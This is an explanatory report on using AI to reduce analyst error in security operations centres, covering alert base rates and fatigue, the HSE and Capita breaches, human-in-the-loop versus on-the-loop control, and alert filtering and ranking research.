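# Using AI analysis to reduce operator error in human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop cyber defence

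## How cyber defenders handle alerts, and the errors they make

Cyber defence protects computer networks against people who try to break into them, steal data or shut them down. Most large organisations give the daily work to a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors their systems and responds to attacks. Monitoring tools raise alerts, which are automatic warnings of possible attacks, and analysts decide what each one means. Analysts sometimes close an alert that marked a real intrusion, but far more often they spend time investigating harmless activity.

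Researchers and software companies now offer artificial intelligence (AI) to help with these decisions. Some systems rank alerts by statistical methods, while others use a large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and writes text, to gather evidence and draft a verdict. A human is in the loop when the system cannot act until a person decides, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse its actions. An operator is anyone who makes or supervises such decisions, including every analyst.

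### One alert, from sensor to report

An intrusion at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research computing centre at the University of Illinois, shows the usual sequence. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs it from the centre's logs and incident report. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker found a database server open to the internet and got in with a user name that had no password. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files to the server, at least one of them malicious. None of this raised an alert. The first came at 03:44, when the server probed 250 outside computers within five seconds.

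The sensor in this case was Zeek, a widely used program that monitors network traffic. Other sensors, such as antivirus software and endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools, run on individual computers. EDR tools record a computer's activity and can block it. A sensor applies rules written by security engineers, who decided in advance what deserves a warning.

Alerts then go to a security information and event management system (SIEM), the central store where a SOC collects and searches its logs. Some are handled automatically. Since 2020 the NCSA has run a router that blocks outside addresses when their behaviour matches a high-confidence pattern, and that morning it cut off the attacker's attempts to scan other machines inside the centre. The remaining alerts wait in a queue for triage, the first decision on whether to close an alert as harmless or investigate it further.

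*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes the common division of labour. Tier 1 analysts triage alerts, tier 2 analysts investigate what tier 1 passes up, and tier 3 analysts do forensics and search for intruders. The most junior analysts therefore see the most alerts, often with little information about each one. An NCSA network alert holds a time, a category, some network addresses and a little other data. To reduce the volume, Zeek merges many scanning events into one summary, which omits the list of machines scanned. Yang and colleagues could identify the targeted machine from the alert itself in only 52% of 14.4 million alerts.

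In the database case, the number of alerts revealed the attack. The server produced 1,100 alerts in under four hours, against an average of 0.14 per machine over a four-hour window. At 07:11, almost three and a half hours after the first alert, an analyst recognised the incident and blocked all traffic to and from the server. Blocking the traffic was containment, an action that limits an attack, and it came before the investigation had properly begun. An hour later, data from outside security vendors confirmed that one of the downloaded files was malicious. By evening the SOC had blocked outside access to the database service on certain other servers.

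The report took far longer. Staff needed other teams' help to recover a copy of the server, which wasn't ready for forensic analysis until 23 December. This was not unusual. Across the 28 NCSA attacks with usable dates, the investigation after an attack lasted 53 days on average and 253 at the longest. Analysts must also justify their verdict in the report, which is a different skill from reaching it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, a study of working analysts, participants often identified true threats correctly but struggled to give accurate, evidence-based reasons.

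### The errors that matter

A miss, or false negative, is a real attack that an analyst judges harmless or never looks at. A false alarm, or false positive, is harmless activity that someone judges to be an attack. Three ratios describe how often each happens:

- Precision = true attacks flagged ÷ everything flagged. It is the share of items called malicious that really are.
- Recall = true attacks flagged ÷ all true attacks. It is the share of real attacks caught.
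- Uninvestigated rate = alerts on which nobody made a decision ÷ all alerts.

Precision and recall can describe the detector, the analyst or the two together, so a quoted figure is hard to interpret unless it is clear which one it describes. A detector with poor precision wastes an analyst's time, but the analyst makes no error by closing its false alarms. A detector can also miss an attack, leaving the analyst with no alert to assess. Of the 11 successful attacks on the NCSA between 2018 and 2022, four set off no network alert that could have exposed them. Account owners noticed two of these, and other tools or outside parties found the rest. Better triage would not have caught these four attacks, which limits what AI can achieve by improving triage.

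The share of alerts that go uninvestigated needs to be reported separately. An alert that nobody opens gets no verdict, so it is not counted as a wrong verdict, but it is still a miss if the alert was real.

An analyst trying to contain an intrusion can act too late, isolate a healthy machine and interrupt the work that depends on it, or cut off one infected computer while the intruder keeps a stolen administrator account elsewhere.

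Configuration errors, such as the passwordless database account, are easy to overlook because people make them weeks or years before the attack. An undocumented change can also make harmless activity look like an attack. When Yang and colleagues ranked the NCSA's most persistent attackers, the top address, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking router and had not documented. Configuration changes can also help detect activity that was missed before. After an intruder used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency without setting off an alert, the SOC wrote a rule for that behaviour, and the rule later detected an insider doing the same thing.

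Practitioners use the term "false positive" loosely. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21. They found that most of what practitioners counted as false positives were benign triggers, in which the rule matched what it was meant to match but the activity had a legitimate explanation. For example, an alert might flag an outdated encryption key on a server that is about to be retired. Better detection rules cannot remove such an alert, because the rule is working as intended. The analyst instead needs knowledge of the organisation, much of which colleagues know but have not written down.

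### Why most alerts are false

Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alerts when the base rate, the share of events that are malicious, is low. For example, if 100 of 1,000,000 events are attacks, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will raise 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones.

| | Attacks | Harmless events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
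| No alert | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts are real, a precision of 0.98%. At 10 minutes each, handling all the alerts takes about 1,683 hours, or a 40-hour week for 42 people.

The general formula shows which number to improve. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless events wrongly flagged, then

precision = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

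Raising recall from 99% to 100% adds one true alert and leaves precision under 1%. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate, *f*, must fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. In their survey, Ndichu and colleagues trace this argument to Stefan Axelsson, who made it about intrusion detection more than two decades ago, and they still count the problem among the main causes of overload.

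Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is therefore a nearly useless measure of an AI tool in this setting. An analyst who closed all 10,098 alerts unread would be right 99% of the time and would miss every attack. Precision measured on an artificial test set also does not carry over to a real queue. The same detector has a precision of 99% on a test in which half the events are attacks. Yang and colleagues point out that public benchmark datasets usually have a much more even mix of attacks and normal events than real traffic, because their makers simulate the attacks within short periods.

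Human review can miss attacks and still send mostly false alerts to tier 2. Suppose an analyst judges 95% of both real and false alerts correctly. Of the 10,098 alerts, the analyst sends about 94 attacks and 500 harmless events to tier 2, and closes five attacks as harmless. About five out of six cases that reach tier 2 are therefore false.

From December 2020 to July 2022, the NCSA's network monitor raised 14,429,534 alerts, and Yang and colleagues could tie 1,114 of them, about 0.01%, to successful attacks. (Ndichu and colleagues cite this as a share of daily alerts, but the count covers the whole 578 days.) That is roughly a hundred times lower than the precision in the worked example, though the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. Another 27% of the alerts came from failed attacks, and a detector's designer would call those alerts correct. At least 49% were benign triggers.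 The researchers could not establish a cause for the remaining 24%, some of which may be attacks that nobody has found. The 0.01% is therefore the share of alerts that turned out to matter, and it is unreliable because it rests on three attacks, one of which, a database intrusion, produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts.

The evidence on workload is stronger. The automatic router dealt with 45% of the alerts, which left about 13,764 a day for a SOC of nine people. If all nine spent eight hours every day on alerts alone, they would have 19 seconds for each, so nobody works through them one at a time. The real total was higher, because the researchers had only the NCSA's network alerts. The NCSA is also a single site with an unusually open network, so other SOCs will have different proportions.

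### Alert fatigue, and how well anyone has measured it

Analysts under such a load are usually said to have alert fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues formally define it as occurring when the rate of uninvestigated alerts, the rate of false alarms or the loss of accuracy over a shift exceeds what a given site can tolerate. They write the loss of accuracy as Δ*Q*(*t*) = *Q*(0) − *Q*(*t*), where *Q*(*t*) is the share of alerts the analyst classifies correctly after *t* hours of work.

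To cope with the load, analysts write blanket suppression rules, which silence a whole category of alert, and skim the queue by severity, opening only what the tool has marked high. Some come to rely on the tool's severity score instead of their own judgement. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it. These habits are understandable when half the queue consists of benign triggers, but they create blind spots in which a careful attacker can go unnoticed. A month before the database break-in, the same attacker scanned the NCSA's machines on five separate days, and each scan raised a single alert. An analyst skimming for severity would have had little reason to investigate any of them.

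How much fatigue harms decisions is less certain than the wide use of the term suggests. Alert counts come from logs and are reliable. Logs also show that the NCSA discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m., although more attacks began outside working hours than during them. It discovered attacks most often on Mondays and least often on Sundays. This pattern probably reflects how many people were on shift, not how tired they were. A decline in accuracy over a shift is central to the definition of fatigue. As evidence of this decline, Ndichu and colleagues cite practitioner reports and analysts' perceptions from interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues, but no experiment that tracked the same analysts' error rates hour by hour.

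Analysts' accounts also differ. The practitioners whom Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed confirmed that their tools had high false-positive rates and that they had to check alerts by hand. In 18 earlier interviews by Kokulu and colleagues, SOC staff were troubled by the volume of alerts but not especially by false positives. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that these staff complained more that managers cared about metrics while analysts cared about whether the tools were usable. Benign triggers may explain part of the disagreement, since an analyst who regards an alert as correct but unimportant will not call it a false positive. Each study had about 20 participants, so neither can show how common these views are.

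Companies that sell security tools have published the most dramatic numbers. A survey by the threat-detection vendor Vectra, reported by Dark Reading in *SOC Teams*, found that 62% of alerts "ultimately just get ignored", that 81% of staff spent at least two hours a day on triage, and that 71% worried every week about missing an attack. These figures are respondents' estimates, and Vectra sells a remedy for the problem. "Ignored" could mean that nobody opened the alert, or that an analyst rightly passed over a known benign trigger, and only the first belongs in the uninvestigated rate. The survey is decent evidence that people in SOCs feel overwhelmed, but it doesn't measure how many attacks they miss as a result.

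### Unheeded alerts at the Irish health service

In May 2021 criminals used the Conti ransomware to encrypt the computers of Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services, and demanded a ransom. Hospitals went back to pen and paper, and recovery took more than four months. *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that the HSE's board commissioned from the consultancy PwC, describes how software detected the intruder several times over eight weeks, but nobody stopped the attack.

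The attack began on 18 March, when a staff member opened a malicious Excel file from an email. On 31 March antivirus software on that workstation detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, two tools that ransomware groups commonly use, but did not block them because it was set to monitor only. On 7 May the attacker moved on to the HSE's servers, and the antivirus software found Cobalt Strike on six of them. The HSE did not notice these alerts until its security supplier pointed them out by email on 12 and 13 May.

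On 10 May one hospital asked its own supplier whether Cobalt Strike alerts were a concern. The supplier answered that the antivirus software had dealt with the threat and the risk was low, but the software had failed to quarantine the files. On 12 May another hospital told the HSE that its network was under attack and that the source seemed to be the HSE. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, identifies this hospital as Beaumont, in Dublin. HSE staff investigated and concluded that the hospital was attacking them, "not the other way around". On 13 May the HSE's supplier listed unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, and the HSE's security team asked colleagues to restart the servers. Restarting is a poor way to remove an intruder, and this one had already installed a mechanism on the first infected workstation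 to survive a reboot.

The attacker launched the ransomware at about one o'clock the next morning. It ran inside the HSE and six hospitals.

Two organisations that had received similar warnings fared much better. The hospital that had contacted the HSE brought in specialist responders, reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts and changed its firewall settings. The Department of Health, alerted by its own supplier on 13 May, called in an incident response firm, which installed EDR software on most of the department's machines. The software stopped the ransomware from running on the vast majority of its systems, including critical servers. PwC judged that a similar response at the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption. Few real breaches are likely to allow a closer comparison, although the HSE's IT estate was far larger and harder to search.

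PwC blamed a lack of expertise to interpret the detections and the absence of any process for acting on them, so alert fatigue is not a good explanation for what happened. The HSE had more than 70,000 devices and about 15 full-time cybersecurity posts, two of them filled by students. It had no team able to monitor and respond to alerts effectively. The ransomware encrypted the server that collected the antivirus alerts, so nobody could establish afterwards which detections had reached the central console. PwC worked from documents and interviews and did not independently verify the information it was given.

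The security operations centre (SOC) at Capita, a British outsourcing company, took more than two days to act on a high-priority alert, against a target of one hour. *Penalty Notice* (2025), from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, sets out the timeline. A malicious file reached an employee's device at 07:52 on 22 March 2023, and the alert fired at 08:00. By 12:21 the attacker was using a domain administrator account, which gives wide control over a network. The SOC acted on the alert at 18:07 on 24 March, about 58 hours after the break-in. Staff quarantined the device, ran antivirus software and changed the user's password, but the attacker had already held the administrator account for more than two days and continued to move through the network. Over 29 and 30 March the attacker copied data relating to 6.66 million people.

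Understaffing seems to have been a large part of the problem in this case. According to the ICO's summary, *Capita fined 14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), the SOC had too few people and had been missing its response targets since at least the previous September. Capita accepted the findings and agreed to pay £14 million, which also covered its failure to limit what a stolen administrator account could reach. Its later remedies included doubling the number of SOC analysts, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins.

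## The difference between being in the loop and on the loop

Whether a human is in the loop or on it depends mainly on what the software does before anyone makes a decision. On the HSE's first infected workstation, the antivirus software only monitored the intruder's tools, while the Department of Health's EDR software blocked the ransomware without waiting for approval.

### Three questions

For any action a security tool can take, whether a person is in or on the loop depends on who starts the action, what happens if the person does nothing, and how long they have to step in.

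| | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the action | A person, often on the system's proposal | The system | The system |
| If the person does nothing | Nothing happens | The action goes ahead, or stays in place | The action goes ahead, or stays in place |
| How long the person has | No limit, though the attacker gains the same time | Until the action does harm that nobody can undo | No time, because nobody is watching or nobody can intervene |

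If a tool asks an analyst for approval but proceeds by itself after five minutes without an answer, the analyst is on the loop, even if the screen has an "approve" button. When a SOC has no night shift, the human is out of the loop until morning, because nobody is there to use the tool's override, however good it is.

People's role in the loop can differ from one decision to another within the same product. Under a resolve-benign protocol, for example, the AI closes the alerts it judges harmless and people review only the rest. People are in the loop for the alerts they review and out of it for the ones the AI closes, unless someone later checks a sample.

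Both terms have other uses. In machine learning, "human in the loop" often means that people label the data a model learns from, and they may have no say over any live decision. Some security companies describe analysts who read an AI's finished investigations and give it feedback as "on the loop". That feedback may improve the AI's later verdicts, but an analyst who can only give feedback cannot stop an account suspension in progress.

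### Where the terms come from

The idea behind the distinction is older than the terms. Engineers studying remote-controlled machines developed the theory of supervisory control, in which a person gives a machine its goals, watches it work and steps in when necessary. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), set out a ten-step scale from full human control to full computer control. In the middle of the scale, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the next step, it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. At the step after that, it acts first and then informs the person. A SOC tool can work in any of these three ways, and the last two count as on the loop.

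Military writers popularised the phrases. The US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan* (2009) predicted that people would increasingly move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) classified weapons as human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop or human-out-of-the-loop, depending on whether a human must order each use of force, can override it or has no part in it.

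The US military still uses the phrases. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, describes a revision of targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April and has not published. The revised doctrine treats current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". That statement does not specify who decides which decisions are critical, which a SOC that uses both arrangements also has to settle.

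### Directive 3000.09

In the same month as the Human Rights Watch report, the United States turned the distinction into weapons policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is the reissued version of that policy. Its definitions do without the word "loop" and divide weapons by who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. It may still track those targets, rank them and choose when to fire.
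- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further help from an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

Semi-autonomous weapons roughly correspond to a human in the loop, and operator-supervised weapons to a human on the loop. The original 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* used the term "human-supervised" instead of "operator-supervised".

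All these weapons must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department also requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons need no such review. Neither do supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they select only equipment, not people, as targets. The department therefore accepts supervision instead of target-by-target approval when attacks are too fast or too numerous for an operator to handle one at a time. SOC managers make much the same argument for automatic containment.

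The directive does not govern that containment, however. Its scope clause excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) pointed out. The 2012 version excluded "cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations", so the newer wording is, if anything, broader. The exclusion may not last, because on 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle.

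Even as an analogy, the directive's definition of supervision is a useful test. It requires that an operator can intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. An automatic account suspension would usually pass, because an analyst can restore the account in seconds. Automatically wiping a server would fail unless the tool gave the analyst enough time to stop it. The directive also requires an interface that shows operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform, and gives them clear procedures for switching functions off. A SOC could adopt these requirements voluntarily.

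### A stolen password at 02:10

An invented case illustrates the difference. An intruder has stolen the password of an accountant at a manufacturing company, and at 02:10 uses it to log in and connect to the company's file server.

By 02:12 an AI tool has gathered the evidence. The accountant has never logged in at night, the connection comes from a country where the company has no office, and the computer doesn't belong to the company. The tool rates the password as probably stolen and recommends suspending the account and cutting its connections. The intruder looks around and at 02:16 starts copying files at 2 gigabytes a minute. The only analyst on shift is busy with another alert until 02:31 and then needs five minutes to check this one.

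**In the loop**, the tool's proposal joins the queue at 02:12, and nothing happens to the account until an analyst approves it. The analyst opens the case at 02:31 and at 02:36 approves the suspension, which takes effect at once. By then the intruder has been copying data for 20 minutes and has 40 gigabytes. If the company had no night shift and the first analyst arrived at 08:00, the intruder could have copied nearly 700 gigabytes.

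When the analyst is on the loop, the tool acts at once. At 02:12 it suspends the account and notifies the analyst, before the intruder has copied anything. At 02:36 the analyst finishes checking and leaves the suspension in place.

With a human on the loop, the analyst has five minutes to veto the tool's action. At 02:12 the tool gives notice that it will suspend the account at 02:17. The analyst is still busy and nobody objects, so the tool suspends the account. By then the intruder has been copying data for one minute and has taken 2 gigabytes. The analyst opens the case at 02:31, 14 minutes after the veto period ended.

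When the operator is out of the loop, the tool suspends the account at 02:12 and notifies nobody. The intruder gets nothing, but the company may not learn of the intrusion for some time.

Acting at once looks clearly better if the login was malicious. But if the accountant was logging in from a hotel abroad to finish the annual accounts, the tool would have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence, and acting at once would have interrupted legitimate work.

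| Arrangement | Files copied, if an intruder | Time locked out, if the accountant |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop, analyst on shift | 40 GB | None |
| In the loop, nobody until 08:00 | Nearly 700 GB | None |
| On the loop, acts at once | None | 24 minutes |
| On the loop, five-minute veto | 2 GB | 19 minutes |
| Out of the loop, help desk opens at 08:00 | None | 5 hours 48 minutes |

The table assumes that the analyst always judges correctly. It also shows that a veto period shorter than the analyst's response time does little to help the accountant. A 30-minute veto period would let this analyst prevent the mistake, but it would give an intruder as much time as keeping the analyst in the loop. On a night with nobody on shift, it would still be better than waiting for approval, because the tool would act at 02:42, after 26 minutes of copying, limiting the loss to 52 gigabytes.

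Whether analysts are in or on the loop also affects which mistakes they can make. Delay is the typical error in the loop, but the analyst can also give the wrong answer. They might approve locking out the real accountant because the three suspicious facts looked convincing. Or they might refuse to lock out an intruder because they remember that the finance team works late at this time of year. The intruder then carries on, and the file records that a person has checked the login.

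An analyst on the loop typically errs by failing to notice a problem. The alert about the suspension arrives among many others, and people tend to watch a system less closely when it is usually right. If the tool has suspended the accountant by mistake, the account stays suspended. If it has suspended the right account but the intruder has a second one, nobody looks for it. The analyst can also step in too late, for instance after the accountant has missed a filing deadline. The analyst can even reverse a correct action, for instance by restoring the account after the intruder phones, claims to be the accountant and complains about the lockout.

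A wrong refusal and a wrong reversal come from the same kind of misjudgement, but they may not delay the intruder equally. After a reversal at 02:36 the intruder has copied nothing and has to start again, while after a refusal at 02:36 the intruder already has 40 gigabytes and keeps going.

### The case for each arrangement

Accountability is the usual argument for keeping a person in the loop. If a tool cuts a hospital's laboratory off the network, the hospital will want to know who decided that, and a named analyst who weighed the evidence can answer for it. The Department of Defense applies responsibility more widely in its policy on autonomous weapons, and expects appropriate care from the people who authorise or direct their use as well as from those who operate them. By the same reasoning, a SOC manager who writes a rule for automatic suspensions is accountable for what the rule does,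 and can write it during the working day with colleagues to check it. The analyst's approval adds accountability only if the analyst has time to think. At the NCSA, analysts would have had 19 seconds for each alert, so approving everything would have put a name on each decision but involved very little judgement.

People also argue that AI isn't yet reliable enough to act alone. According to the Bloomberg story, Anthropic, which supplies AI to the Pentagon, fell out with it because the company insisted, for this reason, that humans should make the final decision to use force. Unlike the argument from accountability, this one weakens as the systems improve.

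Local knowledge is a stronger reason to put an analyst in the loop in a SOC, because analysts need it to recognise benign triggers. In the 02:10 case, someone in finance may know that the accountant is abroad, while the AI tool has only the login records. Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues describe the same gap between teams of people in *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*. Security analysts understand the technical signs of an attack, operational staff understand what the business needs, and each group reads the same data differently. Putting an analyst in the loop helps only if the analyst has the missing knowledge or can get it quickly. At 02:36, when the finance department is asleep, the analyst may know little more than the tool.

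The argument for being on the loop is speed. The NCSA's analyst cut off the intruder's server hours after it began scanning, but the scan took seconds, which is too fast for any approval step. In many attacks the harm from waiting comes early, because the copying of files can't be undone.

Automatic action is just as fast when it is wrong, so a faulty rule can suspend a thousand accounts before an analyst has read the first notice. An attacker who learns what triggers a suspension can also set it off deliberately and lock out the staff who would respond to the attack. Supporters of automatic containment reply that the tool can have limits, such as a maximum number of suspensions an hour, after which it needs an analyst's approval. Directive 3000.09 has a comparable rule for weapons, which must break off or get further input from an operator if they can't complete an engagement within the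 intended time and area.

Whether a tool should act before anyone approves depends on how much harm a wrong action would do compared with waiting. Those harms are very different when the action affects an accountant's login and when it affects a hospital's laboratory.

### Several arrangements in one SOC

The NCSA combined the two arrangements during an intrusion into its database. Its router blocked outside addresses automatically, while an analyst decided to cut off the server. Wrongly blocking an unknown address usually does little harm, but cutting off a database stops the work of everyone who relies on it.

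The company in the 02:10 case could divide its decisions in a similar way. It might let the tool block outside addresses with nobody watching, and let it suspend ordinary accounts with an analyst on the loop. The file server would stay connected until a person decided to disconnect it, since that would stop work across the company. Administrators' accounts are harder to place because an intruder who holds one can do the most harm, but suspending it may lock out the person who would repair the damage.

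The division can also change with the time of day. By day, when an analyst would answer within two minutes, the company loses little by requiring approval for a suspension. At night, the same requirement could delay the suspension by hours. But a SOC that changes its rules at 18:00 has to make the change obvious, or an analyst may assume that the tool has already acted when it is waiting for approval.

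### Schemes that match autonomy to tasks

Researchers have tried to make this division systematic. Yaich and colleagues, who work at a French research institute, at Airbus Protect and at RTE, which runs France's electricity grid, list 29 functions of a SOC, from choosing data sources to sharing intelligence about threats. They rate each function on three scales:

- the kind of thinking it needs (fast, slow or none);
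- the attention it needs (high, low or none);
- the number of people involved (one analyst, several people in the SOC, or the SOC together with the rest of the business).

Few functions suit full automation. Those that do include extracting data, triggering detection rules and carrying out technical actions such as suspending an account. Choosing which action to take does not, because it needs slow thinking, close attention and several people. On this analysis, the difficult part of the 02:10 case is deciding whether to suspend the account, and the suspension itself is routine. A tool that does both at 02:12 automates a decision that Yaich and colleagues would leave largely with people.

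They then define four kinds of AI agent, called Assistant, Auto-Pilot, Companion and Operator, and assign them to roles within a five-level model of autonomy. The idea comes from aviation and self-driving cars. Their "Operator" is software, whereas an operator in this report is always a person. They also add a thirtieth function to the list, configuring and supervising the agents, so delegating tasks to AI creates some new work for analysts.

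The list of functions is based on an expert-reviewed breakdown of SOC practice in several industries. The ratings are judgements and are sometimes inconsistent. For example, rule maintenance is given as an example of low-attention work, but administering detection rules is listed among the tasks that need slow thinking and high attention. Yaich and colleagues claim the classification, the agent roles, a software architecture and the thirtieth function as contributions, but not a trial with analysts.

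*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers with Trusted Autonomy* (Ahmad Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach. It defines five levels, from manual work to full autonomy, each with a role for the human and a threshold of trust that rises with the risk of the task before the AI may act alone. The paper illustrates the scheme with an LLM assistant in a simulated cyber range, an artificial network built for security exercises. The demonstration is closer to practice than a classification on paper, but it cannot establish that analysts who follow these levels make fewer errors than analysts who divide the work some other way. That would take a comparison in which both groups handle the same cases, including some that the AI gets wrong.

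## Sorting the alert queue and choosing what people review

Much of the AI in a SOC runs before an analyst opens an alert. The NCSA's staff could not have read every alert, so software or habit determined which ones they saw. Software can filter out likely false alarms, rank what is left, or group related alerts into one incident.

| Operation | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
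| Filtering | Every alert | A shorter queue, with the rest closed | It closes a real attack, and nobody looks |
| Ranking | The alerts in the queue | The same alerts in a new order | A real attack lands below the point where analysts stop |
| Grouping | Single alerts, often from one machine | Fewer, larger incidents | An attack joins a harmless group, or one attack ends up in several |

Filtering errors are the hardest to discover, because a wrongly closed alert leaves the queue with a verdict attached and looks like finished work.

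### Filtering out likely false alarms

A filter that follows a resolve-benign protocol estimates from an alert's details how likely the alert is to be harmless, and closes it if the estimate passes a threshold. The threshold should let the filter close as many alerts as possible while keeping the false-negative rate, the share of real attacks that the filter closes, under a limit. Ndichu and colleagues put the usual limit in production systems at 2%.

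*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a filter that ran for six months in a SOC at Sophos, a security company that monitors other organisations' networks and employs two of the three authors. AACT categorises each new alert by the detection rule that fired or, failing that, by the alert's title. It then looks up what analysts did with earlier alerts that were in the same category or involved the same account or machine, over short and long periods, both for that customer and across all customers. A classifier trained on past decisions uses this history to estimate whether an analyst would open an investigation. AACT closes the alerts that score below a threshold and ranks the rest for analysts, whose decisions are added to the history.

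With this design, once an analyst decides that an intruder has taken over an account, the next alert about that account scores higher without anyone retraining the model.

AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts in the six months, after Sophos had removed duplicates and applied its rule-based filters. It closed 61% of them, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%. In the data on which Turcotte and colleagues trained the system, analysts had put 161,886 of 1,202,868 alerts (13%) into investigations. If the live alerts had the same mix, AACT closed roughly 5,700 that deserved investigation. Investigations in the training data held about five alerts each, so in many of these cases another alert from the same attack probably reached an analyst. However, the published rate is calculated per alert, so it can't be used to work out how many investigations never began.

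The rate is also calculated as if the analysts' decisions were correct. If tired analysts had been closing a dangerous category of alerts for months, AACT would learn to close it too, and analysts would no longer see those alerts or be able to correct the mistake. Ndichu and colleagues make a similar point about training labels in general, which may contain biases caused by fatigue.

Analysts can check a random sample of closed alerts as one safeguard. On the estimate above, about one closed alert in 330 deserved investigation, so a sample of 1,000 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Checking that sample at 10 minutes per alert would take 167 hours. A better filter wrongly closes fewer alerts, so people must check more closed alerts to find its errors.

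There are also peer-reviewed results from working SOCs, mainly from Tao Ban's group at a Japanese research institute. In a survey that Ban co-authored, Ndichu and colleagues report that his 2021 filter caught 99.598% of the most critical alerts at one organisation and wrongly flagged 0.001% of the rest, but the features in the 2021 study are not public. A 2023 system from the same group cut false positives by 53%, though the study didn't follow the system over time.

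### Ranking what remains

Ranking alerts does not close any of them, so its value depends on how far down the queue analysts read. Moving an attack from position 900 to position 300 does not help if the shift ends at position 200. Most SOC tools can sort alerts by severity, the level that the detection rule's author assigned, so a more sophisticated ranking has to do better than severity sorting.

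Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, made this comparison. They work mainly at Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute. Risk-based alerting is a practice popular among users of Splunk, a widely used SIEM. Instead of showing analysts every alert, the system adds up risk points for each user or machine and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The researchers turned this into a ranking. They scored each alert from 0 to 1 on five cues and took a weighted average:

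- severity, as set by the rule's author;
- accumulation, meaning many alerts on one machine within about a minute;
- variety, meaning several different rules firing on one machine within about an hour;
- rarity, meaning a type of alert that seldom occurs;
- irregular timing, since false alarms from automated tasks tend to recur on a schedule.

Variety received the largest weight, 44% on average. An attack with several steps tends to set off several rules, while a misconfigured program usually sets off the same one again and again.

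The researchers tested the ranking on eight sets of alerts, choosing the weights for each from the other seven. Their main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen real alert scores above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. The combined ranking averaged 0.92, and ranking by severity alone averaged 0.72. Six of the eight sets form three pairs, each from a single simulated attack, so for those six the test data was not fully independent of the data used to choose the weights.

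In the set with the lowest base rate, 44 of 9,186 alerts were real. An analyst who read only the top 10% would have seen 43 of the 44 with the combined ranking and about 29 with severity order. In the next hardest set, the analyst would have seen 50 of 51 real alerts with the combined ranking and about eight with severity order. Even with the combined ranking, roughly 95% of the alerts in the top 10% of the first set were false.

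These are counts of alerts, not attacks. Each set contains a single attack with many steps, so an analyst working in severity order would also have seen some sign of it. The ranking would have given that analyst more evidence, probably earlier, but the test cannot show that the ranking would have caught an attack that severity order missed.

The best results also depend on scoring each alert partly by what happens afterwards, so an hour-long window delays the score by half an hour. In the 02:10 case from the previous section, the intruder would have copied about 48 gigabytes before the tool could score the first alert. When the researchers let the method use only earlier alerts, the average fell from 0.92 to 0.75, and in one set it was 0.53, barely better than chance. They call this drop manageable, but it removes most of the method's advantage over sorting by severity alone.

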